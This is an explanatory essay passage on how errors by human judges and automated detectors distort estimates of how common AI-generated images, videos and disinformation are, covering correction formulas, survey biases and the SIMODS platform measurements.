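Detectors usually produce a score, and somebody must decide how high it has to be before an item counts as AI-generated, so detectors have thresholds and biases, as people do. TechSpot reports that Microsoft's own detector has a 95% success rate, but a single percentage has the same weakness for detectors as it does for people.

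Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026), in *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, tested five commercial detectors for NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources. They took 15 authentic photographs related to the Iran war, published by credible outlets, and used AI to make two altered versions of each. In one, they improved the lighting and blurred the background. In the other, they changed the photograph's meaning, for example by making a ship appear to be sinking. They counted a detector score of 50% or more as a verdict of "AI".

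| Detector | Authentic photographs called AI | Versions with a changed meaning called AI | Lightly retouched versions called AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScamAI | 6 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 93% |
| ZeroGPT | 3 of 15 | 14 of 15 | 80% |
| AI or Not | 1 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 87% |
| Hive | 0 of 15 | 9 of 15, or 73% | 27% |
| Sightengine | 0 of 15 | 5 of 15 | 27% |

NewsGuard gives two figures for Hive that don't match. Across all five tools, 13.3% of verdicts on authentic photographs were false alarms. The two tools with no false alarms were also among the weakest at catching serious alterations, as one would expect if they had a high threshold for flagging a photograph. AI or Not did well on both counts, so the tools differ in their ability to tell altered photographs from authentic ones as well as in their thresholds.

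Fifteen photographs are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A tool that wrongly flags 18% of authentic photographs would get all 15 right about one time in 20. Hive had no false alarms in this test, but it had already rated an authentic video of Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu drinking coffee as 96.9% likely to be AI-generated. He had posted the video to rebut rumours of his death, and social media users cited Hive's result as proof that he was dead. Blachez and colleagues think a filter that blurred the background may have caused the error.

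How to read the last column depends on what counts as AI-generated content. If the term means material that AI made or substantially altered, brighter lighting and a soft background hardly qualify, and ScamAI's 93% is mostly false alarms. ScamAI's co-founder defended flagging such pictures because AI had edited them. An auditor who uses a detector adopts its maker's definition, often without knowing what it is.

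General-purpose AI models can also act as detectors. On the portraits that people judged about 85% correctly, the best models of July 2026 reached a d′ of up to 3.4, far above the human figure, but many strongly favored one answer. Claude Fable 5 caught every AI-generated portrait but also labeled 22.7% of the real photographs as AI. Claude Opus 4.8 answered "AI" 86.9% of the time. Llama 4 Maverick judged 98.5% of real photographs to be real but caught only 9.1% of the portraits made with ChatGPT-4o. For these models, choosing a better threshold could matter more than improving their ability to distinguish the images.

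Automated detectors did much worse on crisis videos. Liang and colleagues ran seven conventional detectors on their clips and measured the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen generated video a higher score than a randomly chosen real one, which is 50% for guessing. The detectors had scored between 67.6% and 98.6% on earlier public test sets, but they averaged between 43.9% and 57.3% on the crisis clips, depending on the generator. A detector's good results on its maker's own test set are therefore weak evidence that it will work on footage from a new generator.

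Simulated sharing made detection even harder. The researchers imitated what happens to a video as it passes between platforms by recompressing the clips, halving their resolution, cutting the frame rate to eight frames per second and adding a fake news badge. They then tested AI models that other researchers had trained to detect generated video, in five configurations. The average hit rate fell from 46.0% on the original clips to 29.9% after recompression alone and 1.4% after all four changes. Adding only the badge to the recompressed clips roughly halved the hit rate, to 14.0%.

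After all four changes, the detectors' average accuracy across real and generated clips was 47.1%, which implies a false-alarm rate of about 7%. They flagged authentic videos more often than generated ones. An auditor who ran them on videos downloaded from a messaging app might report almost no AI-generated content, and most of the videos the detectors flagged could well be real.

### What the tests leave out

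Many tests use equal numbers of AI-generated and authentic items, and some tell participants so. Real feeds rarely have that mix. If only 5% of the pictures in a feed are AI-generated, Emil will judge 88.5% of them correctly and Dora 61.5%, although they scored the same on the test. People may also change their thresholds when they expect more or fewer fakes, so a rate measured on one mix may not apply to another. Errors also distort any estimate of how common AI-generated content is, most of all when it is rare.

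Test participants know that some of the items are fake and must judge each one. People scrolling through a feed usually don't ask whether each item is fake, so they will probably catch fewer fakes than in a test and wrongly reject fewer authentic pictures. *As Good as a Coin Toss* notes that earlier studies often gave people unlimited time or instant feedback, and offers its more realistic conditions as a reason for its low scores on audio and video. That is plausible, though the earlier studies also used different material.

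Finally, tests usually leave out the context around an item. The same paper deliberately excluded captions, likes and comments, and didn't account for people checking a source. Outside the laboratory, a person can look up who posted a photograph and whether other cameras recorded the event. People confirmed that the Netanyahu video was authentic, for example, by comparing it with other images from the same café. Somebody who checks in this way can do much better than any of these tests suggest, even if they can't see any flaw in the picture. But few people seem to check. On r/RealOrAI, where members must explain why they think something is AI-generated, Elmas found that only 4% of the comments giving reasons traced an item to its source, while 70% relied on how it looked or sounded.

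## How misjudged content distorts estimates of prevalence

When people or detectors misjudge individual items, any prevalence figure based on their judgments is wrong too. In the crisis-video test, Liang and colleagues' reviewers recognised 52.9% of the clips from commercial generators and called 22.8% of the real clips generated. These are laboratory rates, and people judging an ordinary feed would have different ones, but they illustrate the problem. Suppose an auditor asks people to sort 1,000 videos from a feed, 50 of which are AI-generated. At these rates, the sorters would catch about 26 of the 50 AI-generated videos and wrongly flag about 217 of the 950 authentic ones. The auditor would report that 24% of the feed is AI-generated when the true figure is 5%, and only about one in nine flagged videos would be AI-generated.

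### The apparent share

The same sum works for any feed. Let π be the true share of AI-generated items, *s* the hit rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. The AI-generated items that people catch make up π*s* of the feed, and the authentic items that they wrongly flag make up (1 − π)*f*. Adding the two gives the apparent share, *q*:

*q* = π*s* + (1 − π)*f*

| True AI share | AI-generated items caught | Authentic items flagged | Apparent AI share |
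|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 22.8% | 22.8% |
| 5% | 2.6% | 21.7% | 24.3% |
| 20% | 10.6% | 18.2% | 28.8% |
| 50% | 26.5% | 11.4% | 37.9% |
| 80% | 42.3% | 4.6% | 46.9% |
| 100% | 52.9% | 0% | 52.9% |

A feed with no AI-generated content appears to be almost a quarter AI-generated, and one that is half AI-generated appears to be 38%. The apparent share *q* equals the true share π only when missed fakes exactly balance false alarms. This happens when π = *f* / (1 − *s* + *f*), where *s* is the proportion of AI-generated items correctly identified and *f* is the proportion of other items mistaken for AI-generated ones. At these rates, that point is about 33%. The apparent share is too high when the true share is below 33% and too low when it is above.

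Misjudgement also obscures changes in prevalence. If AI-generated content grew tenfold, from 1% of the feed to 10%, the apparent share would rise only from 23.1% to 25.8%. At low prevalence, most of the items the auditor flags are false alarms, because there are so many more authentic items to misjudge. At a true share of 5%, a one-point rise in the false-alarm rate changes the apparent share 19 times as much as a one-point rise in the hit rate.

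The same problem affects surveys of defensive gun use, some of which implied many millions of uses a year in the US. According to the Harvard School of Public Health's *Gun Threats and Self-Defense Gun Use*, the public health researcher David Hemenway explained how false positives inflate estimates of rare events and found the claim of many millions invalid. If 1% of people have had an experience, 99 of every 100 respondents can wrongly report it and only one can wrongly leave it out. Deepfake scams and sexual deepfakes are also rare enough that most people can err only by reporting one they haven't experienced.

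The way an auditor codes "uncertain" answers also affects the estimate. Liang and colleagues' reviewers answered "uncertain" in 5.3% of judgements on real clips and 6.5% of judgements on clips from commercial generators. An auditor who counted these answers as "AI" would have a hit rate of 59.4% and a false-alarm rate of 28.1%. The feed that is 5% AI-generated would then appear to be 30% AI-generated instead of 24%.

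### Correcting the figure

Anyone who knows the two error rates can run the sum backwards. Rearranging the equation gives

π = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978) showed that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is. For the example feed, (24.3 − 22.8) / (52.9 − 22.8) gives the true prevalence of 5%.

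However, the correction is sensitive to small errors in the false-alarm rate. An auditor who put that rate at 20.8% instead of 22.8% would get a corrected share of about 11%, and one who put it at 24.8% would get about −2%, which is impossible. A two-point error in the hit rate would move the corrected share only between 4.7% and 5.4%. An auditor with a limited budget should therefore spend most of it on testing authentic items, although published tests tend to focus more on how many fakes people catch.

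*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, a 2026 guide for epidemiologists by Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, explains that a corrected prevalence estimate below 0% or above 100% means the assumed error rates could not have produced the data. As long as people flag fakes more often than authentic items, the share of all items they flag must lie between their false-alarm rate (the share of authentic items they flag) and their hit rate (the share of fakes they flag). So if people call 24% of a feed AI-generated, their false-alarm rate on that feed cannot be 30%, even if a laboratory test found that rate.

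Their worked example shows how much a corrected prevalence can depend on a few test cases. Of 225 pregnant participants in an East African health study, 12 (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. In a separate check, the test detected 94.1% of infections and gave one false positive among 32 people without HIV. Correcting for these errors gives a prevalence of 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About four-fifths of the variance comes from those 32 people. If none of them had tested positive, the corrected figure would have been 5.7%, and if two had, it would have been about −1%.

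The correction magnifies errors more as the hit rate approaches the false-alarm rate, because it divides by the difference between them. People with the error rates from *As Good as a Coin Toss* would report 35.4% for a feed with no AI-generated content and 38.8% for one made entirely of it. Since the apparent share can vary by only 3.4 points, an error of one point in it shifts the corrected share by about 29 points. When the two rates are equal, the apparent share is the same at every prevalence, so no formula can recover the prevalence from it.

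The error rates also have to suit the material and the people judging it. Edwards, Cole and colleagues (2023) found that a single pair of error rates gives nearly unbiased prevalence estimates if the items used to measure them are a random sample from the population of interest. Otherwise the correction has to account for whatever makes the rates vary. The rates for judging images vary a lot. *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025) reports that one group of people caught 58.3% of the AI-generated images among scenes of everyday life, while a second group caught 39.6% among images of more sensitive, high-stakes situations. An auditor who measured the hit rate on everyday images would therefore have the wrong rate for war photographs.

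In the same study, 70% of the everyday group and 89% of the high-stakes group also said they lean towards "AI-generated" when they cannot decide. Yet the high-stakes group missed most of the AI-generated images. Since 59.5% of all its answers were right, it must have done much better on the real ones, which is the opposite of what we would expect from people who mostly leaned towards "AI".

### What a Bayesian version adds

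The Rogan–Gladen formula treats the error rates as known, whereas a Bayesian analysis treats both error rates and the prevalence as uncertain. The researcher starts with a range of plausible values for each, all between 0% and 100%, and a computer works out which combinations fit both the results from the feed and the test of the judges. This gives a range of prevalences with a probability attached, and the range can never go below zero.

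Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, reanalyzed a disputed study of coronavirus antibodies in Santa Clara County, California, allowing for uncertainty in the test's error rates. The study found 50 positive tests among 3,330 people, or 1.5%. After adjusting for differences between the sample and the county, its researchers reported a prevalence of 2.5% to 4.2%, or 50 to 85 times the official case count. But the test had given two false positives in 401 samples known to be negative, and a somewhat higher false-positive rate could have produced all 50 positives. Gelman and Carpenter's 95% interval for prevalence was 0 to 1.8%.

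Suppose people judge 1,000 items from the example feed, and the auditor measures their error rates on 400 AI-generated and 400 authentic items. The plain correction gives a prevalence of 5%, with a 95% interval from about −11% to 21%. A Bayesian analysis that begins by treating all prevalences as equally likely gives roughly 0 to 19%. This range shows the uncertainty that a bare 5% would hide, but it is still wide. Narrowing the plain interval to two percentage points either way would take nearly 38,000 judgements on the feed, and the same number each on AI-generated and authentic test items.

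A Bayesian model can also allow error rates to differ between studies, which suits AI content because each test uses different fakes, but the result then depends more on assumptions. When Gelman and Carpenter let the antibody test's accuracy vary freely between studies, the upper limit for prevalence rose to 16%, because only three studies had measured how many infections the test detected. When they assumed, reasonably, that its accuracy could not vary that much, the interval was 0.1% to 2.1%. For AI content, the share of fakes detected changes with every new generator, so nobody has comparable grounds for assuming that it is stable.

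### From items to people

Surveys count people who report having seen a deepfake, so small chances of error on each item add up. In a hypothetical country with no political deepfakes, each voter sees 36 authentic political items during a campaign and has a 1% chance of mistaking any one of them for a deepfake. If those chances are independent, about 70% of voters (0.99³⁶) make no mistake. The other 30% would sincerely tell a pollster that they had seen a deepfake, about the same share as in the Demos poll of UK voters.

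The 1% false-alarm rate is an assumption, but it is far below any rate found in the laboratory tests. At the 22.8% rate from the crisis-video test, 40% of people would report a fake after seeing two authentic clips, and practically everyone would after 36. In real polls, nowhere near that many people report one, so people must raise far fewer false alarms while scrolling than during a test, or forget most of them.

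In practice, false alarms are not independent, since suspicious people raise more of them. If a tenth of voters had a 10% chance of mistaking each genuine item for a deepfake and the rest never made that mistake, the average false alarm rate would still be 1%, but only about 10% of voters would report seeing a deepfake.

In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023) showed 361 UK adults five authentic videos of Tom Cruise and showed another 354 the same videos with a deepfake in place of one. Neither group received a warning. Afterwards, 34.1% of the people who had seen only authentic videos said they had noticed something out of the ordinary, compared with 32.9% of those who had seen the deepfake. The video that both groups picked out most often was authentic. "Out of the ordinary" is vaguer than "AI-generated", and the study used only one very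 good deepfake of one actor. But counted per person, the hit rate and the false-alarm rate were practically equal, so the share of people in this study who noticed something gives no information about how many saw a deepfake.

The opposite error is just as easy to produce. Suppose half of all voters saw one political deepfake each, recognised it one time in five and never took an authentic item for a fake. Only 10% would report seeing a deepfake, although the true figure is 50%. If a person sees *k* deepfakes and *m* authentic items, the chance that they report at least one deepfake is 1 − (1 − *s*)ᵏ(1 − *f*)ᵐ, and very different combinations give the same answer:

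| Deepfakes each voter saw | Authentic items each voter saw | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Voters who report a deepfake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36 | not needed | 1% | 30% |
| 1 | 13 | 20% | 1% | 30% |
| 3 | 36 | 11% | 0% | 30% |

A poll result of 30% is compatible with a country where nobody saw a deepfake and with one where everybody saw three.

### False trends

If publicity makes people more suspicious, the errors in a repeated survey change from one year to the next and don't cancel out in the comparison, though pollsters often assume they do. In the country without deepfakes, a year of news stories about them might raise the false-alarm rate from 1% to 2% per item. The share of voters who report seeing one would then rise from 30% to 52%, and newspapers could wrongly report a surge in deepfakes.

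Correcting with an old error rate can make the estimated change in prevalence less accurate. If a feed stays 5% AI-generated while the false-alarm rate rises from 22.8% to 26.8%, the apparent share rises from 24% to 28%. An auditor who still used last year's false-alarm rate would correct the 28% to about 18% and report that AI-generated content had more than tripled.

Some evidence suggests that publicity raises false alarms. *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, 2022) found in experiments that a general warning about deepfakes made people disbelieve the accompanying video clips, whether they were real or fake. Lewis and colleagues found that people who already knew about deepfakes were 11.6 points more likely to report something odd, after adjusting for age and other traits, but were not measurably better at noticing the actual deepfake.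 That comparison cannot show that the knowledge caused the suspicion. The Reddit community that judges puzzling pictures also became more likely to answer "AI" over a year, though it had many reasons to.

By contrast, *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* reports three experiments in which a general warning did not change whether people thought a video was a deepfake. The warning did make them less likely to believe that the person who appeared to confess in the video was guilty. Because the video was a deepfake, the experiments don't show how the warning would affect the false-alarm rate. They do suggest that a warning can weaken trust in a video without making people call it fake, an effect that a poll covering only sightings of deepfakes would miss.

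Better generators can produce the opposite error, in which surveys miss real growth in AI-generated content. If people's ability to recognize this content in everyday life fell as much as it did in Epoch AI's comparison of image generators, from 71% to 54%, and false alarms were negligible, the amount of it could grow by almost a third with no increase in what people reported seeing. Suspicion is probably rising while fakes improve, so the results of a yearly poll could stay flat even though both are changing.

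### The link between exposure and distrust

Surveys often find that people who report more exposure to fakes also trust the media less. This may be because distrustful people are readier to call authentic content fake, not because fakes destroy trust. Suppose that in the country without deepfakes, trusting voters have a false-alarm rate of 0.5% per item and distrustful voters have a rate of 2%. After 36 authentic items, 17% of the trusting voters and 52% of the distrustful ones would report having seen a deepfake. Distrustful voters would report exposure about three times as often, even though both groups saw the same content and no deepfake changed anyone's trust.

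Controlling for age or education does not remove this distortion, because it comes from the trait under study. The remedy is to measure error rates separately for trusting and distrustful people and correct each group's estimate with its own rates, as Edwards, Zivich and colleagues recommend whenever errors differ between groups. A survey could do this by showing every respondent a few items of known origin, but it would still need many authentic items per group, for the reasons that made the corrected 5% so uncertain.

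Differences between age groups can mislead in the same way. In Lewis and colleagues' experiment, about 44% of participants below the median age reported something odd after watching only authentic videos. The figure for the older half, across both groups, was about 23%. So when younger people report seeing more deepfakes, as they did in the Turing Institute's survey, part of the gap may be a difference in suspicion.

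### False memories

Reports could also exceed the truth because people remember content that never circulated. Some respondents in the Turing Institute's survey remembered deepfakes that the researchers had invented. Allcott and Gentzkow (2017), in *Social Media and Fake News in the 2016 Election*, had found the same with false headlines. About 15% of people recalled the average fake headline that had circulated before the election, and about 14% recalled the average invented one. Their explanation is that people who find a headline plausible may assume they probably saw it.

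Unlike a false alarm, this error involves no item to misjudge, so a test with real and AI-generated pictures would not detect it, and correcting with that test's false-alarm rate would not remove it. Surveys can measure it by asking people whether they recall invented items. Allcott and Gentzkow subtracted recall of invented headlines from recall of real fakes, as the Turing Institute's researchers later did, and put true recall of the average fake at 1.2 percentage points. They then scaled that up by the number of Facebook shares and estimated that the average adult saw and remembered about one of the fake stories in their collection. The subtraction assumes that the invented headlines were as plausible as the real fakes, and it leaves out people who saw a fake and forgot it.

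### Judging well and still guessing badly

If people overestimate how common harmful content is because they mistake harmless items for harmful ones, those who judge individual items well should estimate its prevalence accurately. Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*, using toxic comments rather than AI-generated ones. Across three surveys of 1,090 US adults, people guessed on average that 41% of active Reddit accounts had posted at least one severely toxic comment over an 18-month period, while an earlier analysis of the platform's data had found 3.1%. They also guessed that 47% of Facebook users had shared false news, while a study had found 8.5%.

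In the second survey, 185 people read how the Reddit researchers had defined toxicity, then looked at 20 comments and picked out those that the researchers' software had classed as severely toxic. They did this very well, with an average d′ of 2.45 and almost no bias toward either answer. That is equivalent to catching about 89% of the toxic comments and wrongly flagging about 11% of the rest. Yet the same people guessed that 45% of accounts had posted toxic comments, and all but eight of them overestimated the share.

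This makes false alarms less likely to be the main explanation, but it doesn't rule them out. With an 11% error rate, someone who read five harmless comments from each account would wrongly mark 44% of harmless accounts as toxic, though few people read Reddit account by account. The true share of toxic accounts also depends heavily on the definition. The 3.1% figure covers accounts with comments that the software predicts nine in ten readers would find toxic. If five in ten is enough, 33.1% of accounts qualify and the overestimate shrinks to about eight points. Participants' success on the 20 comments suggests that they understood the strict definition, but a test made up of clear cases wouldn't show whether they relaxed it for borderline ones.

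Lee and colleagues' explanation is that people mistake a large amount of content for a large number of people posting it. In the first survey, participants estimated that the accounts posting toxic comments produced 38% of everything on Reddit, close to the true 33%, but they overestimated the number of these accounts more than tenfold. Lee and colleagues add that people may shift their guesses about small groups towards the middle of the scale, and that the news draws attention to the worst behaviour.

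The same could happen with AI-generated content, where a few prolific accounts can fill a feed. If it does, correcting for false alarms would fix answers to "Have you seen a deepfake?" but not to "How common are deepfakes?" or "How many people post them?" The last two questions ask people to generalise beyond what they saw, and they can get this wrong even if they recognised every item correctly.

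Overestimates may themselves do some harm. In the third survey, Lee and colleagues told some of the 611 participants the true figures and gave the others a text about the history of Reddit. Those who learned the true figures felt more positive and saw less moral decline in the US, but their general trust in other people did not change. The text with the true figures was only two paragraphs long, and participants answered immediately, so the effect may not last.

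### Underestimating AI in personal messages

Zhu and Molnar (2025) concluded in *Blissful (A)Ignorance* that people underestimate how common it is to use AI to write or edit messages. They surveyed 647 US adults in November 2024 and asked how many Americans had ever used an AI chatbot to write or edit a message to somebody else. The average guess was 42.4%, but 45.7% of the participants said they had done so themselves in the previous two weeks alone.

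The sample makes that conclusion doubtful. The guesses were about the whole country, but the benchmark came from participants recruited on Prolific, a website for paid studies. About 60% of them had at least a bachelor's degree, and 72% had used a chatbot in the past two weeks. A nationally representative survey that Zhu and Molnar cite found that 39% of Americans aged 18 to 64 were using generative AI in August 2024. If using AI to write messages was less common nationally by the same proportion, about 25% of Americans had done so in those two weeks. The share who had *ever* done so would be higher, but the study doesn't show whether it was above or below 42.4%.

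The experiment in the same paper is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on how typical the participants were of the country's chatbot users. Each participant read an email that ChatGPT had written for someone called Alex, such as a thank-you note or a job application, and rated Alex's character. People told that Alex had used AI rated him far lower than people told that he had written every word. Those told nothing about the email's origin rated him as highly as if he had written it himself, so they seem not to have considered AI at all. The ratings from people told that the origin was uncertain implied that they put the chance of AI use at about 19%.

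Participants here showed almost none of the suspicion common in surveys about online videos. This may be consistent with Lee and colleagues' result if people overestimate what is conspicuous and unpleasant but overlook what is invisible and ordinary. Two studies of such different behaviour can't establish that explanation, but they do show that a false-alarm rate measured on viral videos would badly mislead a researcher who applied it to emails between friends.

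### Thinking that others are easier to fool

Survey answers also depend on whether a question is about the respondents themselves or other people. People tend to think that media influence others more than themselves, which psychologists call the third-person effect. Someone who expects to recognise a deepfake but assumes that others won't can report no harmful experiences and still rate deepfakes as a grave danger to elections.

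Surveys can detect misjudgments about how easily people are fooled by asking respondents how likely they are to be fooled and how likely the typical person is. If the sample represents the population, the average answers to the two questions should be about the same, because both describe the same people. If the averages were 15% and 40%, at least one would have to be wrong, and finding out which would take a test with real and fabricated items.

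It is unclear how strong the effect is for AI-generated content. Fu and Li (2026), in *We Are Equally Vulnerable?*, collected 726 questionnaires about AI-generated misinformation and found that people thought they too were easily influenced by it. Those who perceived stronger effects, on themselves or on others, were more likely to take corrective action against misinformation, but no more likely to take restrictive action. The study measured beliefs about influence, so it can't show whether people were as vulnerable as they thought.

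Zhu and Molnar's participants guessed that 34% of their friends, relatives and close colleagues had ever used AI to write a message, compared with 42% of Americans in general. A pollster who asks how often "people" encounter or use AI-generated content may therefore get a higher figure than one who asks about the respondent's friends and family, even if respondents know no more about one group than the other.

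## Samples of what platforms show

Researchers who sample posts directly don't have to rely on what people remember or guess, but they must still decide which posts to collect and who will judge them, and they can usually use only the data platforms let them access. SIMODS (Structural Indicators to Monitor Online Disinformation Scientifically), a European project, documents these choices unusually well. Science Feedback, a non-profit that reviews scientific claims, leads the project with partners that include a Catalan university and fact-checkers in Spain, Poland and Slovakia. SIMODS has measured mis/disinformation on six platforms twice, in spring and October 2025.

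### How SIMODS builds its sample

Fact-checkers first drew up about 100 search terms each in French, Spanish, Polish and Slovak. The terms cover the Russia–Ukraine war, climate change, health, migration and national politics. Half are neutral, such as "Zelensky" or "migrants". The other half are ambiguous, such as "vaccine side effects", or typical of false claims, such as "climate scam". The fact-checkers dropped any term from the second half if its first 20 search results contained no viral misinformation.

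For the October wave, the team collected about 3.3 million posts with roughly 18 billion views. It asked every platform for a random sample, but only LinkedIn supplied one, so elsewhere the team mostly searched for the terms. It then used an AI model to check up to 20,000 posts per platform and language and remove irrelevant ones, such as celebrity gossip and sport.

From the remaining posts, the team drew a random sample of 500 per platform and country, with each post's chance of selection proportional to its views. The share of sampled posts that are misleading therefore estimates the share of views that went to misleading posts, which is closer to exposure than a plain count of posts would be.

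Professional fact-checkers put each post into one of nine categories. "Mis/disinformation" means a verifiably false or misleading claim that may cause public harm. "Borderline" posts feed a misleading narrative without stating an outright falsehood, and "unverifiable" ones are mostly opinion. Prevalence is then

mis/disinformation posts ÷ (mis/disinformation + credible + unverifiable posts)

A second fact-checker independently judged a random fifth of the posts and agreed with the first on 85% of them. Many of the disagreements were about whether a post was credible or unverifiable, which doesn't affect prevalence because both categories are in the denominator. To calculate confidence intervals, the team recomputed the results 1,000 times from resampled posts, each time randomly changing labels as often as the second review had changed them.

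Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe*, published in March 2026, gives the October results. For each post they judged to be mis/disinformation, the fact-checkers also recorded whether it contained AI-generated images or video.

| Platform | Mis/disinformation | 95% interval | Share of it with AI-generated elements | AI-generated mis/disinformation |
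|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 25.0% | 22.6–27.5% | 24% | 6.0% |
| Facebook | 14.9% | 13.2–16.8% | 7% | 1.0% |
| YouTube | 12.3% | 10.6–13.9% | 19% | 2.3% |
| X | 10.6% | 9.0–12.2% | 4.4% | 0.5% |
| Instagram | 7.7% | 6.5–9.2% | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| LinkedIn | 1.0% | 0.5–1.5% | none found | 0% |

The last column multiplies the two shares. On TikTok, 25% × 24% gives 6% of the posts in the denominator. Health claims made up 57% of TikTok's AI-generated mis/disinformation and 61% of YouTube's. In one YouTube video, an AI-generated "Dr. Isabela Navarro", in a white coat and with fake diplomas behind her, claimed that honey can raise testosterone in humans. The video had 61,700 views and no AI label.

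### Why 6% of the sample isn't 6% of the feed

The 6% excludes several kinds of post that people see on TikTok. If we put the borderline and abusive posts back into the denominator, it falls to about 4.5%. Adding the irrelevant posts that got past the AI filter would lower it further. In the spring wave, TikTok's prevalence was 20.1% by the project's definition but 11.2% of everything the fact-checkers looked at. The same proportional reduction would turn October's 6% into a little over 3%.

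These figures all concern posts about five contentious subjects, and nobody outside TikTok knows what share of its viewing those subjects make up. If the share were a tenth, AI-generated mis/disinformation about them would account for 0.6% of viewing. Fakes on other subjects, such as invented celebrity news, would add to that, but SIMODS didn't measure them.

The choice of search terms also raises the figures. Suppose 10% of the views found with neutral terms were misleading, against 40% with loaded terms. If each half of the list brought in the same number of views, measured prevalence would be 25%. If loaded terms accounted for only a fifth of what people actually watch on these subjects, the true figure would be 16%. Science Feedback criticises an earlier pilot by the company TrustLab for searching with disinformation-related terms, which shows what people find when they look for such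 material. The loaded half of the SIMODS list has a milder form of the same problem.

Experts who advised on the European indicators recommended comparing disinformation with other content on similar subjects. Without that restriction, a platform full of dance videos would appear to have little disinformation, however bad its health advice was. Restricting the sample to certain topics also makes platforms easier to compare, except for LinkedIn, whose posts came from a random sample. No list of suspicious phrases shaped that selection, which may explain part of the gap between LinkedIn's 1% and TikTok's 25%.

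For the AI column, fact-checkers identified AI images and video by eye, and Science Feedback did not test them on items of known origin. They left out AI-written text because it is too hard to spot. Fact-checkers trace sources for a living, so they probably do better than the students who judged crisis videos for Liang and colleagues, but we don't know how much better. If they caught 60% of the AI-generated posts and raised no false alarms, TikTok's true share would be 40% instead of 24%. Science Feedback says the figures indicate rapid growth, but this was the first wave to measure AI, so the project has no earlier figures to compare them with.

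### Labels on misleading AI posts

Only 16.5% of the AI-generated mis/disinformation in the sample carried a visible AI label. The figure was 14% for TikTok, 1.8% for Facebook, 0.9% for YouTube and zero for the other platforms. Both the full report and Science Feedback's shorter public summary, *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe*, present the platform figures as the share of each platform's own AI-generated posts that had a label.

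The three figures can't be each platform's own labelling rate, because an overall rate can't be higher than the rate on every platform. They add up to 16.7%, which matches the 16.5% total apart from rounding, so they must be shares of all the AI-generated mis/disinformation in the sample. They fit a total of 109 posts, 18 of them with labels: 15 on TikTok, two on Facebook and one on YouTube. TikTok's own rate was therefore higher than 14%. If a little over half of the 109 posts came from TikTok, as the prevalence figures suggest, about a quarter of TikTok's posts had a label. YouTube's rate would still be only a few per cent.

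### How much depends on the search terms

In *Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media*, Amarasinghe, Romano and colleagues (2026) used the spring data to separate three sources of uncertainty and work out which of the project's choices matter most.

Sampling error was the simplest to calculate, and the researchers used a standard formula. To account for annotators' errors, they took the posts that both a junior and a senior fact-checker had judged, counted how often the junior's label changed after discussion, and applied changes at the same rates to the posts that only the junior had judged. To account for the choice of search terms, they repeatedly drew new lists at random from the original, with some terms repeated and others left out, and recalculated prevalence from the posts each new list would have found.

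| Platform | Sample estimate | Interval, chance in drawing posts | Interval, annotators' errors | Interval, choice of search terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 20.1% | 17.9–22.6% | 19.7–21.9% | 12.6–25.5% |
| X | 8.7% | 7.3–10.4% | 8.3–10.1% | 5.9–14.0% |
| YouTube | 6.8% | 5.4–8.4% | 7.5–9.2% | 4.4–9.5% |

The search terms widened the intervals by far the most. On TikTok, the interval's width grew from under 5 percentage points to 13. For French-language TikTok, the estimate was 43.1%, with an interval from 23.0% to 52.9%. Correcting for annotators' errors mainly changed the estimates, raising them on all six platforms. On YouTube, the estimate rose from 6.8% to 8.3%. Junior fact-checkers working alone therefore seem to miss more mis/disinformation than they wrongly flag.

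The intervals for Facebook and Instagram hardly changed because the researchers had no record of which term had found which post there, so they couldn't redraw the list. The small change therefore isn't evidence that the search terms mattered less on those platforms. Even where the list could be redrawn, each new one came from the same pool, so on average half its terms were still loaded, and it couldn't include a phrase that the fact-checkers never thought of. The wide intervals show how much the result depends on particular terms, but they don't correct for the list's lean towards contentious ones.

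The published October intervals account for chance and annotators' errors but not for the choice of terms. If that choice mattered as much as it did in spring, the interval for TikTok's 25% would be roughly 19% to 31%. The interval for the 6% for AI-generated mis/disinformation would be about 4.5% to 7.5%, even if the 24% were exact.

Reported prevalence rose between the two waves from about 20% to 25% on TikTok and from about 8.5% to 12% on YouTube, and stayed broadly stable elsewhere. If both waves used the same lists of search terms, some of the uncertainty from those terms cancels out in the comparison. But TikTok and YouTube are also the two platforms that gave the team access to their research interfaces in time for the October wave, so the way it collected posts changed on the same platforms where prevalence rose. The rise may be real, but a third wave that collected posts as in October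 would be better evidence. The overall agreement between waves shows that the results are repeatable. Science Feedback also takes it as confirmation that the method is sound, but a biased list of search terms would produce similar results each time.

### What platforms publish about themselves

Meta said in 2024 that AI made up less than 1% of fact-checked misinformation, which is almost the same measure as the fourth column of the SIMODS table. In October 2025 SIMODS put the AI share of mis/disinformation at 7% on Facebook and 2.6% on Instagram. AI tools improved a lot in the year between these figures, which also cover different countries and use different counting rules.

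Meta's figure doesn't account for how many people saw each item, whereas SIMODS favours posts with many views. *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024's Global Elections* (Clegg, 2024), the original source of the figure, doesn't state how many fact-checkers' ratings it is based on. It is also unclear whether the "social topics" that Meta counted would include a fake doctor selling a cure. This matters because health was the largest subject among the AI-generated posts that SIMODS found on TikTok and YouTube.

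Some of the most consequential posts were probably missing. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians*, recalls that Meta used to forbid its fact-checkers from flagging false posts by politicians. Under that rule, a candidate's AI-generated fake would have been in neither the numerator nor the denominator.

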